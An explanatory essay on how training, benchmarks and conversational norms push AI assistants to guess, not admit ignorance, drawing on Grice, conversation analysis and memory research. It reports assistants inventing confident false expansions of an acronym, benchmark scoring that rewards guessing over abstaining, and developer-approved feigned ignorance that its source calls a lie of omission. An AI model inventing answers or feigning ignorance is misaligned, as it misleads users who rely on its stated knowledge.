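# How training for helpful conversation discourages AI assistants from saying "I don't know"

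## What an honest non-answer is and where an assistant has to choose

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are large language models (programs that generate text word by word) that their developers have trained further to hold helpful conversations. When a user asks something the assistant has not learned and could not work out, it can give an honest non-answer, a reply that truthfully says it does not know or cannot determine the answer. Often it instead produces a hallucination, a plausible false statement given as fact. Researchers trace part of the problem to training and testing, where an answer tends to score higher than an admission of ignorance.

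"What does PGGB stand for?" is a question of this sort. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three assistants this on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three expansions are wrong. Three replies to one question cannot show how often assistants do this, and the models are now a year old, but the example is useful for sorting out what else an assistant might have replied.

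### The kinds of reply

A correct answer, "Production Guild of Great Britain", appears as one possible output in Kalai and colleagues' diagram of how such errors arise, beside "I don't know" and an invented expansion. An assistant that had learned only a little about the guild in training could have hedged, which means giving an answer while marking doubt about it, for instance "I think it may be the Production Guild of Great Britain". A hedge still gives the user an answer, and that answer may be false, as in "I think it may be Perfect Guard Group Buy".

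Kalai and colleagues think a reliable human assistant would have said "I don't know" or asked for more context. A clarifying question makes sense when the user has the missing information. For example, a user who saw the letters in a film's credits could say so, which would shorten the list of candidates. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives the example of a blurry photograph of a pill bottle (OpenAI, 2025). When the user asks what the pill is for, the assistant should say that it cannot read the label and ask for the name of the medication. OpenAI counts both "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill looks like ibuprofen as violations.

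In an honest non-answer, the assistant says that it doesn't know. It may lack a fact that plenty of people know, as with PGGB, or the answer may be unavailable to everyone, as with the birthday of a person who appears in no public record. In a safety refusal, the assistant declines because answering could do harm or break a rule, whether or not it knows the answer. A question about PGGB gives it no such reason to decline.

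Feigned ignorance is worded like an honest non-answer, but it is a lie, because the model has the information and replies as if it did not. OpenAI's 2025 document permitted this in narrow circumstances. In one example, a developer has built a bot named Fred on GPT-4 and instructs it to keep that fact from users, and OpenAI marks "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" as compliant. In another, a user probes whether three chemicals combine into a weapon, and the approved reply is that the assistant is not aware of any such application. OpenAI itself calls this reply a lie of omission, and justifies it on the grounds that a determined user could guess repeatedly and treat each refusal as confirmation. Even so, for secrets of this kind, the company ranked refusing above a lie of omission, and a lie of omission above an outright false statement. A researcher who counts "I don't know" replies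 by wording alone will count these lies as honest.

Researchers call several of these replies abstention, but they differ on which replies count. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusing to answer a query. In its framework, a system should abstain if the question is unanswerable, if the model's confidence in its reply is too low, or if the question or reply conflicts with human values. The last condition covers safety refusals. The survey also counts replies that lay out several perspectives without choosing one, and cautious answers with a disclaimer. It recognises partial abstention too, where the assistant says it cannot answer and then guesses at the answer.

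For studying ignorance, it is more useful to define abstention narrowly, as declining to answer because of insufficient knowledge or confidence. The difference affects how one reads a published abstention rate, because a model could score high in the broad sense by refusing dangerous requests and still guess at every acronym it is given.

### Counting answers and abstentions

Suppose an assistant is asked 100 factual questions. It declines 30 and answers 70, getting 56 right and 14 wrong. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 70%, and 80% of its answers are right.

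Suppose an assistant answers 70 of 100 questions, getting 56 right and 14 wrong, and declines the other 30. Suppose also that, when made to answer those 30, it gets 6 right and 24 wrong, which brings the totals to 62 right and 38 wrong. Declining the 6 was over-abstention, which is declining questions the model would have answered correctly, while declining the other 24 had spared the user false answers. An experimenter can count over-abstention only by getting the model to answer the questions it declined, because otherwise there is no answer to check.

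An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. The assistant got 56 of its 70 answers right, which is 80%, so it was calibrated on them if it stated 80% confidence in each and overconfident if it stated 95%. Kalai and colleagues explain the idea with an analogy from the statistician Dawid, in which it should rain on about 30% of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

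Calibration does not remove over-abstention. If the assistant had given itself a 20% chance of being right on each of the 30 questions it declined, it would have been calibrated on those too, but it could still have got 6 of them right. An assistant that declines questions it has some chance of getting right will lose some correct answers, and it is an open question how many are worth losing to avoid the errors.

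To abstain well, a model needs higher confidence on the questions it will get right than on those it will get wrong. Calibration does not guarantee this. An assistant that answered 62 questions correctly and gave 62% confidence for each of the 100 would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but its confidence figures would not help it decide which questions to decline.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models with very different coverage on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer model therefore had 48% coverage, with about 46% of its answers correct, while the older one had 99% coverage, with about 24% correct.

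The newer model, GPT-5-mini, probably declined some questions it could have answered correctly. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule alongside each question, so that a model could tell when to guess, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

### Where training can reward or penalise a non-answer

Developers build an assistant in stages, and the prospects of a non-answer differ at each one.

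In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. The text has no labels for true and false, so "I don't know" is just one more continuation, likely wherever similar passages contain it. Kalai and colleagues prove, under stylised assumptions, that even if the text had no errors and many admissions of ignorance, the model would still make errors about facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays that appear once or never. Their theorem treats "I don't know" as a valid output, so the result does not come from defining abstention as failure. In their 2024 survey, Wen and colleagues found no experimental research on abstention at the pretraining stage.

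The developer next trains the model to imitate demonstrations, which are example replies to example requests. The model becomes more likely to give a non-answer if the demonstrations include one for questions it cannot answer, and less likely if they answer every question. The developer has to match the examples carefully to what the model knows, because examples that teach it to decline can also teach it to decline too often.

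People then compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer uses these preferences to train a reward model, which predicts which reply people will prefer. The assistant learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Its behaviour therefore comes to reflect how raters feel about non-answers, including any expectation they bring from human conversation that a question deserves an answer. But Wen and colleagues warn that a model will abstain too often if the preference data favour abstention or the reward model puts too much weight on safety.

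Many developers also use verifiable rewards, which are training scores that a program computes by checking an answer against a known correct one. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, an honest non-answer always scores 0, while an invented answer has some chance of scoring 1. A designer can instead give non-answers their own score, and whether training then discourages them depends on the score chosen.

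Finally, developers choose among candidate versions by their results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues reviewed popular benchmarks and found that most grade each reply as right or wrong and give no credit for declining, which makes guessing the better policy. Developers also use benchmark results to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so a scoring rule can shape a model that never trained on the benchmark. If a technique makes an assistant more honest about its ignorance but lowers its benchmark score, developers may drop it.

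### What developers say they want

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec, which reorganises the guidance around five underlying values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An earlier revision, in August 2026, had added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar both philosophically and in practice.

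In the October 2025 version, OpenAI explicitly ranked the possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, cite the December 2025 version for a shorter form of the ranking (correct answer, then no answer, then wrong answer) and call it vague.

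The ranking puts outcomes in order, but an assistant has to choose a reply before it knows the outcome. Suppose it has a guess about PGGB with a 30% chance of being right. A right guess is better than "I don't know" and a wrong one is worse, so whether to offer it depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none, which the ranking doesn't specify. The harm from a wrong answer also varies with the subject, and Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. OpenAI's 2025 text gave a rule of thumb for this, that the assistant should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does, with more caution as the stakes rise.

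Anthropic has quantified the trade-off, at least for testing. Kalai and colleagues cite its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical report on that model, for a "net score" that adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for an incorrect answer. Under that rule, a model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. A 50% cut-off is hard to defend for every subject, but it sets a higher bar for answering than a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

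Developers also consider the drawbacks of not answering. In its 2025 examples, OpenAI accepted "I'm not sure" when a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin". A hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a text. The model can't realistically recall this one, so the approved reply recommends a tool that can compute it. For the word "hello", whose hash appears in many programming tutorials, the approved reply gives the hash, and OpenAI counts even adding "If I remember correctly" before the right string as a minor fault.

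OpenAI similarly wants an assistant to attempt a hard competition math problem before admitting that it can't solve it. It grades "This question is too hard for me" as a violation. If the assistant tries two approaches, fails, says so and offers to continue, OpenAI still counts that as a minor fault, the same grade it gives to a flawed solution whose doubtful assumption the assistant points out.

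Commercial pressure also discourages non-answers and caveats. When OpenAI updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model in March 2026, it announced fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, and attributed the changes to user feedback. Some of those dead ends may have been safety refusals, and an assistant can drop a needless caveat without becoming less honest. But a developer who trains against caveats has to keep the warranted ones, and users who complain about a caveat cannot always tell whether it was warranted.

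None of these documents describes how the models behave. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec "a north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, which presents OpenAI's own test of how well its models follow it.

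## How conversation treats "I don't know"

A person who asks a question usually expects the other person to answer it and not to make the answer up. These expectations conflict when the other person doesn't know. The philosopher H. P. Grice described this conflict and how speakers resolve it in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), as part of a theory of how people convey more than their words literally mean.

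Grice saw conversation as usually a joint effort with a shared purpose. His cooperative principle is that each speaker should contribute what that purpose requires at that point. He compared this to two people mending a car. If one needs four screws, the other should hand over four, not two or six.

Grice then set out more specific rules, which he called maxims, under four headings. Under Quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Under Quality, a speaker should try to say what is true, and so should not say anything they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Under Relation, a speaker should be relevant. Under Manner, a speaker should be brief and orderly and avoid obscure or ambiguous wording.

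Grice suggested that truthfulness matters more than the other maxims. He noted that people criticise a long-winded speaker more mildly than one who says something while believing it to be false, and that the other maxims arguably apply only once the speaker is being truthful. In his kitchen example, a cook who needs sugar does not expect a helper to hand over salt, so a helper who has no sugar does better to say so.

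### When the maxims clash

In Grice's example, A and B are planning a holiday in France. Both know that A would like to visit a friend, C, if the detour isn't too long. A asks where C lives, and B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France."

The reply is less informative than A needs, so it breaks the first maxim of Quantity. But to be more exact, B would have to name a town without adequate evidence, which would break a maxim of Quality. If B guessed Nîmes and C lived in Nice, A might plan a day around the wrong town. The vague reply still helps a little, because A can drop the visit if the route stays in the north.

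A can work out why B was so vague. B knows that A needs a more exact location, and nothing suggests that B is refusing to help. B would therefore have named the town unless doing so violated another maxim, most likely the one about evidence. A concludes that B doesn't know which town it is. B has conveyed this without saying it, which Grice calls an implicature.

If B had said only "I don't know", A would have learned directly that B didn't know, but would not have learned the region. "I don't know" alone is the most informative honest answer B can give only if B has no idea where C lives.

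A speaker can also opt out by openly declining to cooperate in the way a maxim requires. Grice's example is "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed." A listener would not conclude from this that the speaker is ignorant, and would probably conclude the opposite. An assistant opts out in this way when it refuses a request for safety reasons.

Suppose instead that B knows the town, would rather A didn't visit, and still says "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is true, but A wrongly concludes that B doesn't know. Grice calls this quietly violating a maxim and warns that it is liable to mislead. An assistant that feigns ignorance misleads in the same way, except that its "I'm not sure" is also false.

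Whether a hearer takes a vague reply as a sign of ignorance depends on what the hearer thinks the speaker knows. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a former pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader knows that the teacher taught the pupil, so ignorance can't explain the omission. The reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy and that the teacher would rather not say so in writing.

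Grice does not specify how much evidence is adequate. If B half remembers a postcard from Nîmes, the maxim doesn't settle whether B should name the town outright, name it with a hedge, or leave it out. Psychologists have run experiments on when people guess and when they hold back.

### What people do when they cannot answer

Grice made up his examples. In *A preference for progressivity in interaction*, Stivers and Robinson (2006) used video recordings of American English speakers, including families at dinner, housemates cooking and patients seeing doctors. They collected about 260 sequences in which someone in a group asked a question, and focused on questions that seek information.

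In about 85% of the sequences, the person asked gave an answer. In about 12%, that person responded in some other way, most often with "I don't know" or something like it. In the remaining 3%, someone else responded or nobody did.

Stivers and Robinson work in conversation analysis, the study of recorded talk, including its pauses and breaths. In this field, a dispreferred response is a permissible reply that speakers typically delay, soften or explain because the other person expects a different kind. The term describes the form of the exchange, not what anyone wants. Someone may be delighted to turn down an invitation and still do it with a pause, a "well" and an excuse.

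They offer four kinds of evidence that non-answers are dispreferred. The frequency of answers is the weakest, since people may know most of what their friends and relatives ask them. The form of the replies is stronger evidence. At one dinner, Shane points to Michael's plate and asks whether the peas are any good. After 0.7 seconds of silence, Michael says he doesn't know. That already explains why he isn't answering, but he also explains why he doesn't know, adding that he hasn't looked at them.

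Questioners also treat silence as a sign of trouble. In one exchange, Lance asks his housemate Gio "MSG?", wanting to know whether a meal contained the flavouring. When Gio doesn't reply at once, Lance changes the question to "No MSG", so that Gio can agree by saying no. Lance evidently takes the silence to mean the answer is no. But Gio isn't sure, and says so after an "uh" and an audible breath.

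The fourth kind of evidence is that people make an effort to avoid giving a non-answer. When a housemate asks Gio whether the French fries are done, he can't see them from across the kitchen. He could say he doesn't know, but he walks to the stove, looks, and says yes.

Others answer without being able to check. In a recording that the conversation analyst Anita Pomerantz had studied earlier, one speaker asks about a building's condition. The other replies that he hasn't inspected it but has driven by a few times, and that "it doesn't appear to be too bad". In another of these recordings, a caller asks how Aunt Kallie is. The other speaker replies, "Well, I suspect she's better", and the caller says, "Oh that's good." The speaker explains only afterwards that Kallie was better when they last talked to Mother. She then checks with Allen, who is with her, and reports that he doesn't know anything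 new "either".

Both speakers admit that their evidence is thin, but at different points. The man with the building gives his evidence before his opinion, so the questioner can discount the opinion from the start. The caller accepts the good news about Aunt Kallie before hearing that it is out of date, and could easily have hung up believing that someone had recent news.

The pressure for an answer is strong enough that other people will step in when the person asked doesn't provide one. A paediatrician asks a six-year-old girl what's wrong. She says nothing for 1.1 seconds and then "I don't know". Her mother already knew the answer but gave her the chance to reply, and starts describing the symptoms only after the girl says she doesn't know. Stivers and Robinson infer that people care more about getting an answer than about getting it from the person asked, and more generally that they want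 the activity behind the question to move forward.

They analysed the recordings case by case and chose particularly clear examples to print, so their work doesn't establish how often people give answers based on weak evidence. The recordings also don't show that questioners are happier with a poor answer than with an honest "I don't know". They also raise the possibility that other cultures rank these preferences differently. In Samoan society, for example, where status matters a great deal, answering for someone of another rank might be improper even after that person has admitted not knowing.

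### Pauses, averted eyes and "I dunno"

The delay before a non-answer also occurs outside American English. Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed responses to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, according to the summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, and ranged from about 7 milliseconds in Japanese to about 469 in Danish. Non-answers came later than answers, and whether a response answered the question was one of four factors that predicted its timing regardless of language.

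The range may be wider than those ten languages suggest. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average gap of 0.75 seconds between question and answer in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, based on 62 questions from conversations. That is about 50% longer than the longest average in the ten-language study. A pause that would suggest trouble among Japanese speakers might be ordinary among Garrwa speakers.

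Gaps of a fifth of a second are surprisingly short, because a person needs about 600 milliseconds to prepare even a single word. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, conclude that people start preparing a response while the other person is still talking. Someone still searching their memory when the question ends will tend to reply late, so the delay gives some information about what they know.

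Listeners use this information, though they can't always tell what caused the delay. Levinson and Torreira give the example of a caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for about two seconds, and answers his own question with "Probably not." The other person could equally have been thinking about it. Reluctance can also delay an answer, which can make it sound much like doubt. *Multimodal Assemblies for Prefacing a Dispreferred Response* (Pekarek Doehler, Polak-Yitzhaki and colleagues, 2021) cites measurements of English telephone calls by Kendrick and Torreira, who found a median delay of 561 milliseconds before dispreferred responses to invitations, offers, requests and similar proposals, against 269 before preferred ones.

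How listeners interpret a pause can also depend on who is speaking. *Can you make me a coffee?*, from the University of Vienna, reports on 100 Polish participants who listened to roughly 100 short conversations. They judged pauses before replies to requests differently for native and non-native speakers, though not on every topic. A non-native speaker may need extra time to find words, which gives the listener another explanation for the pause.

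Speakers can also use "I don't know" to delay an answer. Pekarek Doehler and colleagues studied replies in Czech, French, Hebrew, Mandarin and Romanian that open with an equivalent of "I dunno" and then continue. In a Romanian example, Ana mentions that an employee was on holiday, and Greta asks where. Ana looks away and says that she doesn't know, somewhere the water was warm. Her answer resembles Grice's "Somewhere in the South of France", except that she says she is unsure.

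Pekarek Doehler and colleagues' counts for each language add up to 119 dispreferred replies that opened this way, and the speaker had looked away from the other person in 108 of them. The share was about 90% in each language except Romanian, which had only two cases. For comparison, they cite Robinson's study of yes-or-no questions in English, in which people looked away before 73% of dispreferred responses and 21% of preferred ones.

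Pekarek Doehler and colleagues left out replies in which "I don't know" was only a claim of ignorance, so their result concerns its use as a warning of an awkward reply, not honest non-answers. But it does mean that searching transcripts for "I don't know" will pick up some speakers who go on to answer, and others who say it to avoid disagreeing or to resist a line of questioning.

Researchers also draw the line between answers and non-answers in different places. In other work cited in the 2021 paper, Stivers counts weak replies such as "Maybe" or "Probably" as non-answers. A researcher who counted hedges as answers would find a lower rate of non-answers in the same recordings.

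### What makes a non-answer helpful

By saying that he hasn't looked at the peas, Michael shows Shane that he isn't brushing him off and that looking at them would change his reply. In Grice's French example, A needs background knowledge to tell that B is unable, not unwilling, to say more. A stated reason gives the listener the same grounds. Researchers have tested how users rate AI assistants' non-answers that come with an explanation.

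A reason makes a non-answer more acceptable, but Shane still doesn't know whether the peas are good. Stivers and Robinson make the general point that "I don't know" completes the exchange of question and response without advancing the purpose of the question.

Saying what one does know helps the questioner more than saying only "I don't know." A speaker who replies that C lives in the south, or that the building looks all right from the road, is answering a smaller question than the one asked and has evidence for the answer. The hearer may take it for an answer to the full question, so it matters that the man describing the building says he has only driven past.

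A speaker can also say where to find the answer. Ana, a student in a shared house (not the Ana of the Romanian recording), asks Darci whether she knows the fax number. Darci hesitates with an "uhm", and Brenda says that the number is on the fax machine upstairs. Stivers and Robinson don't count this as an answer, but they note that it serves the same purpose because it helps Ana find the number. Ana then objects that the room is closed, so knowing where the number is only helps her if she can get in.

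An assistant that doesn't know what PGGB stands for could say that it doesn't recognise the abbreviation, that the second G might stand for "Great" if the organisation is British, and that whoever issued the document should be able to tell the user. The guess about the second G is the riskiest part, and the assistant should include it only if it has some basis for it.

### Which signals an assistant lacks

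An assistant's written reply lacks many of the cues people give when they don't know something, such as looking away. A longer delay can indicate that the model wrote more reasoning before answering a harder question, but the user can't easily distinguish this from a delay caused by a long request or busy servers.

An assistant's text is usually fluent whether or not it is correct. DeepSeek began its answer about PGGB with "Of course!", which a person might say when they know the answer and are glad to give it. Likewise, a reader who assumes that speakers have evidence for what they say will take Claude's detail about the New York Stock Exchange as a sign that Claude knows the fund.

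Between people, too much detail can make a speaker seem less certain. Grice describes a speaker who is asked whether something is so, and who not only says yes but adds that it is certain and lists the evidence. If the hearer thinks the speaker is just rambling, they may doubt that the speaker is as certain as they say. Unrequested detail gives an assistant's users little warning of a wrong answer, because assistants often add it to right and wrong answers alike.

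Most signs of human hesitation are lost in text, so an assistant has to express doubt almost entirely through wording, such as "I think" or "I'm not sure". These phrases are useful only if the assistant writes them more often when it is likely to be wrong. Similarly, a developer can have a voice assistant pause or say "um" before some answers, but these hesitations only imitate doubt unless they track the chance of error.

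A user and an assistant, like two people chatting, have nobody to step in as the six-year-old's mother did. But some assistants can search the web or run a program, which is much like Gio's walk to the stove. An assistant that says only "I don't know" when it could look up an abbreviation is being honest but not very cooperative.

Users also have to guess how much an assistant knows. Someone who believes it has read everything may suspect it of withholding something when it replies vaguely, as the employer suspected the teacher. "I can't answer that" is especially ambiguous, since it could mean that the assistant doesn't know or that it is refusing for safety reasons. The assistant can prevent the confusion by saying which it means, as in OpenAI's pill-bottle example.

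### Maxims for assistants, and doubts about them

In *Language Models in Dialogue*, Miehling and colleagues (2024) argue that Grice's four kinds of maxim apply to conversations with AI but that two more are needed, benevolence and transparency. Benevolence concerns harmful content, and transparency includes recognising the limits of one's own knowledge.

Grice's speaker can answer "Somewhere in the South of France" and leave the hearer to infer that the speaker doesn't know which town, because the hearer has a fair idea of what the speaker might know. An assistant's user often has no such idea. Quality keeps the assistant from giving an answer for which it lacks evidence, but doesn't require it to say that it doesn't know. A transparency maxim therefore makes sense, since it would have the assistant add "I don't know which town" to the vague answer.

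Transparency can conflict with other maxims, just as Quality conflicts with Quantity. An assistant that stated its limits in every reply would be long-winded, and users would soon skip those statements. In OpenAI's hash example, even one needless caveat is a flaw. To follow the maxim, the assistant therefore has to recognize when its knowledge is in doubt, and the maxim can't give it that ability.

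Grice's own definition also gives reason to doubt that his theory fits language models at all. Under that definition, a speaker implicates something only if the speaker thinks the hearer can work it out. It is disputed whether language models think anything in this sense. If they don't, an assistant that writes "Somewhere in the South of France" has, strictly speaking, implicated nothing. The user will still infer that the assistant doesn't know the town, and may be wrong, because the same model might name it correctly if asked again.

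Grice also asked why anyone should expect a speaker to follow the maxims. He considered whether conversation is a kind of contract, like the one between two people mending a car together, who share an immediate aim even if each wants to drive off without the other. He gave this up as a general account because it fits quarrels and letters badly. He hoped to show instead that anyone who cares about giving and receiving information has reason to follow the maxims, but he was not certain that he could.

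This hope has less support in the case of an assistant, because an answer can please raters and score well on tests without informing the user. Grice's simpler explanation was that people learn to speak cooperatively as children and would find it hard to stop. He remarked that telling the truth is much easier than inventing lies. That is hardly true for a language model, since writing an invented name like "Perfect Guard Group Buy" takes about as much computation as writing a correct name of the same length.

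These objections weaken the maxims more as an explanation of what assistants do than as a way of judging replies. One can still ask whether a reply would mislead a user who assumes the assistant is being cooperative. The invented expansions of PGGB would mislead such a user, whether or not the models believed them.

This works better for the maxim about evidence than for the one about belief. A user can check an invented expansion against the real one, but can't tell whether the bot Fred is sincere when it says "I'm not sure."

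## When people guess and when they withhold

Recordings of ordinary talk seldom show whether a speaker had any basis for an answer. Survey researchers can check this by asking for opinions on something that does not exist or that almost nobody has heard of.

Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act". Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about two real but very obscure laws, on monetary control and agricultural trade. In both projects, about a third of respondents gave an opinion. When the interviewer began by offering the option of having no opinion, the share fell to about one in ten.

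Bishop and colleagues later invented a "1995 Social Security Reform Act" and asked whether people favoured repealing it. Between 22% and 25% gave an opinion, according to the Faunalytics article *The Illusion Of Public Opinion*.

In *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010), Sturgis and Smith found that people with more interest in politics were more likely to offer an opinion on a fictitious issue, especially if the survey had just asked how interested they were. Perhaps it is awkward to claim an interest in politics and then admit to not knowing about a law. People who knew more about politics were less likely to offer an opinion, though this effect was weaker. Sturgis and Smith concluded that respondents work out what the question probably means and answer that, guided by party loyalty and current debates. Someone with firm views on pensions can therefore answer a question about the Social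 Security act with a sincere opinion about something else, and the interviewer has no way to tell.

Children also try to answer questions that make no sense. Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001), in *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?*, describe a 1980 study by Hughes and Grieve, which suggested that children do this without asking what the question means or showing any uncertainty. Not every answer is a guess, since a child who says "no" to the question about the jumper may only mean that jumpers don't get angry. But a "no" is just as hard to interpret when a police officer asks a child about a real event, and it matters much more there.

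Nobody can have a real opinion on an invented law, so the surveys can't show whether offering "no opinion" also leads people who do have an answer to withhold it. Psychologists have tested this with general-knowledge questions.

### How people decide whether to answer

In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) give the example of a witness who has sworn to tell "the whole truth and nothing but the truth." The first part of the oath gives the witness a reason to report a doubtful memory, and the second gives a reason to leave it out.

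In their model, the witness first retrieves the best candidate answer and judges how likely it is to be right, which they call monitoring. In the second step, control, the witness compares that probability with a criterion that depends on the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one. The witness gives the answer if the probability reaches the criterion, and otherwise says "I don't remember."

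To test the model, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa a general-knowledge test of 60 questions, such as who the first emperor of Rome was. About half the students wrote in their answers and the rest chose from five options. They took the test twice. The first time, they had to answer every question and say how confident they were in each answer. The second time, they could skip questions, and the researchers paid one shekel for each right answer. Some students lost one shekel for each wrong answer and the others lost ten.

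The payments imply a best criterion for each group. If a right answer earns 1 and the error penalty (the points lost for a wrong answer) is *L*, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Skipping earns 0, so answering is worthwhile when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). This correctness threshold is 50% for a penalty of one shekel and about 91% for a penalty of ten.

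Koriat and Goldsmith used the confidence ratings and skipped questions to estimate how confident each student had to be before answering. This threshold averaged 61% with the small penalty and 84% with the large one. The larger penalty made students more cautious, though not by as much as the payments justified. A simple confidence threshold correctly predicted 92% of their decisions to answer or skip.

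### What caution costs

Students who had to write an answer to every question got 47% right. When they could skip questions and faced a small penalty for wrong answers, 76% of the answers they gave were right, but they answered only 38% of all the questions correctly. They avoided many errors but also over-abstained, withholding some correct answers.

The larger penalty made students more cautious, and they answered about 27 of the 60 questions, compared with 31 under the small penalty. The large-penalty group happened to know more, so Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for the difference. After the adjustment, the large penalty raised the share of given answers that were correct from 81% to 89%, but lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 45% to 39%.

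The option to skip did not improve anyone's memory. Only about 1% of the students' answers differed between the two rounds. Other researchers had already found that paying people more for right answers did not help them recall more. People can improve the accuracy of what they report, but apparently only by leaving things out.

A person who withholds only their least confident answers loses few correct ones, because most of those answers are wrong. Koriat and Goldsmith illustrate this with a simulated person who would get half of all questions right by answering every one, and whose confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If this person answers only when at least 50% confident, three quarters of the answers given are right, and about 9 correct answers per 100 questions are lost. Raising the threshold to 90% makes 95% of the answers given right but loses about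 24 more correct answers per 100 questions.

A very strict rule can still make sense if one error would ruin the result. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people forfeited all their winnings if they gave a single wrong answer. A quarter of them made no errors, although the group as a whole also gave fewer right answers.

### When confidence is misleading

All of this depends on people having some idea which answers are wrong. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which many people confidently believe is Sydney. The 30 students again won or lost a shekel per answer.

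On ordinary questions, letting students skip raised the share of their answers that were right from 28% to 75%. On deceptive questions, the share rose only from 12% to 21%, so the students lost money on the answers they chose to give. They required about the same level of confidence before answering either kind of question, but on the deceptive ones their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

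The deceptive questions were also harder, which might have explained the difference. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore assembled a set of ordinary but very difficult questions on which students did as badly as on the deceptive ones when they had to answer everything, getting 11% right. When students could skip questions in this set, 63% of the answers they gave were right. Two people who know equally little can differ greatly in how reliable their answers are if one of them can tell which answers to withhold.

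A penalty for errors can make people more careful without making them much more accurate, because someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will still say so.

### Giving a less precise answer

The students in these experiments could only answer or skip. In conversation, a speaker can also give a vaguer answer, such as Grice's "Somewhere in the South of France." Psychologists call the precision of an answer its grain size, and for dates and quantities they can measure it as the width of an interval.

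Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, asked people to answer each question at two levels of precision, such as a 3-year and a 10-year interval for when Boris Becker last won Wimbledon. People then chose which answer to report, in some experiments while imagining they were expert witnesses before a government committee. They chose the narrower answer about 55% of the time, and mostly chose the wider one when they doubted the narrower. When precise answers paid more, people accepted a greater risk of being wrong.

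Listeners may accept even more risk than that. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to compare two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140–150 and 50–300. Although the researchers told them that the correct number was 159, 90% preferred 140–150, which didn't include it.

The preference for 140–150 over 50–300 is understandable, because 150 is close to the true value of 159, while a range of 50–300 is too wide to be very informative. Yaniv and Foster proposed that people judge an error relative to the precision of the estimate. They divide the distance between the truth and the middle of the interval by the interval's width. This gives 1.4 for 140–150, but 14 for 130–132, which is very narrow and far from the truth. The preference for a narrow answer therefore doesn't extend to every wrong answer. A made-up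 expansion of PGGB, for example, is precise but not nearly right in any useful sense.

People who give estimates also keep them narrow. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 43 people for intervals that they were 95% sure contained the right answer. Only 43% of the intervals did. Another group, told to answer as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, gave intervals that were not significantly narrower. To reach 95%, the typical person in the first group would have had to make the intervals 17 times wider.

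Overconfidence could explain this, but Yaniv and Foster suspected that people were also following the norms of conversation, under which a very wide interval sounds ridiculous. They pointed out that a listener can tell at once whether an answer is informative, but often learns only much later, if ever, whether it was correct.

### When the safe answer is useless

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, proposed that people apply two criteria to an answer, how confident they must be in it and how informative it must be. They give the most precise answer that meets both. If none does, they have to break one criterion or say "don't know".

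Suppose a friend asks a film student and her flatmate when Disney's *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* first came out. Both want to be at least 80% sure before they answer, and both think a range of more than 30 years would be no help. The confidence figures here are invented.

| Answer | Film student's confidence | Flatmate's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1937 | 20% | 2% |
| 1935–1939 | 55% | 10% |
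| 1930–1939 | 85% | 25% |
| 1925–1954 | 97% | 60% |
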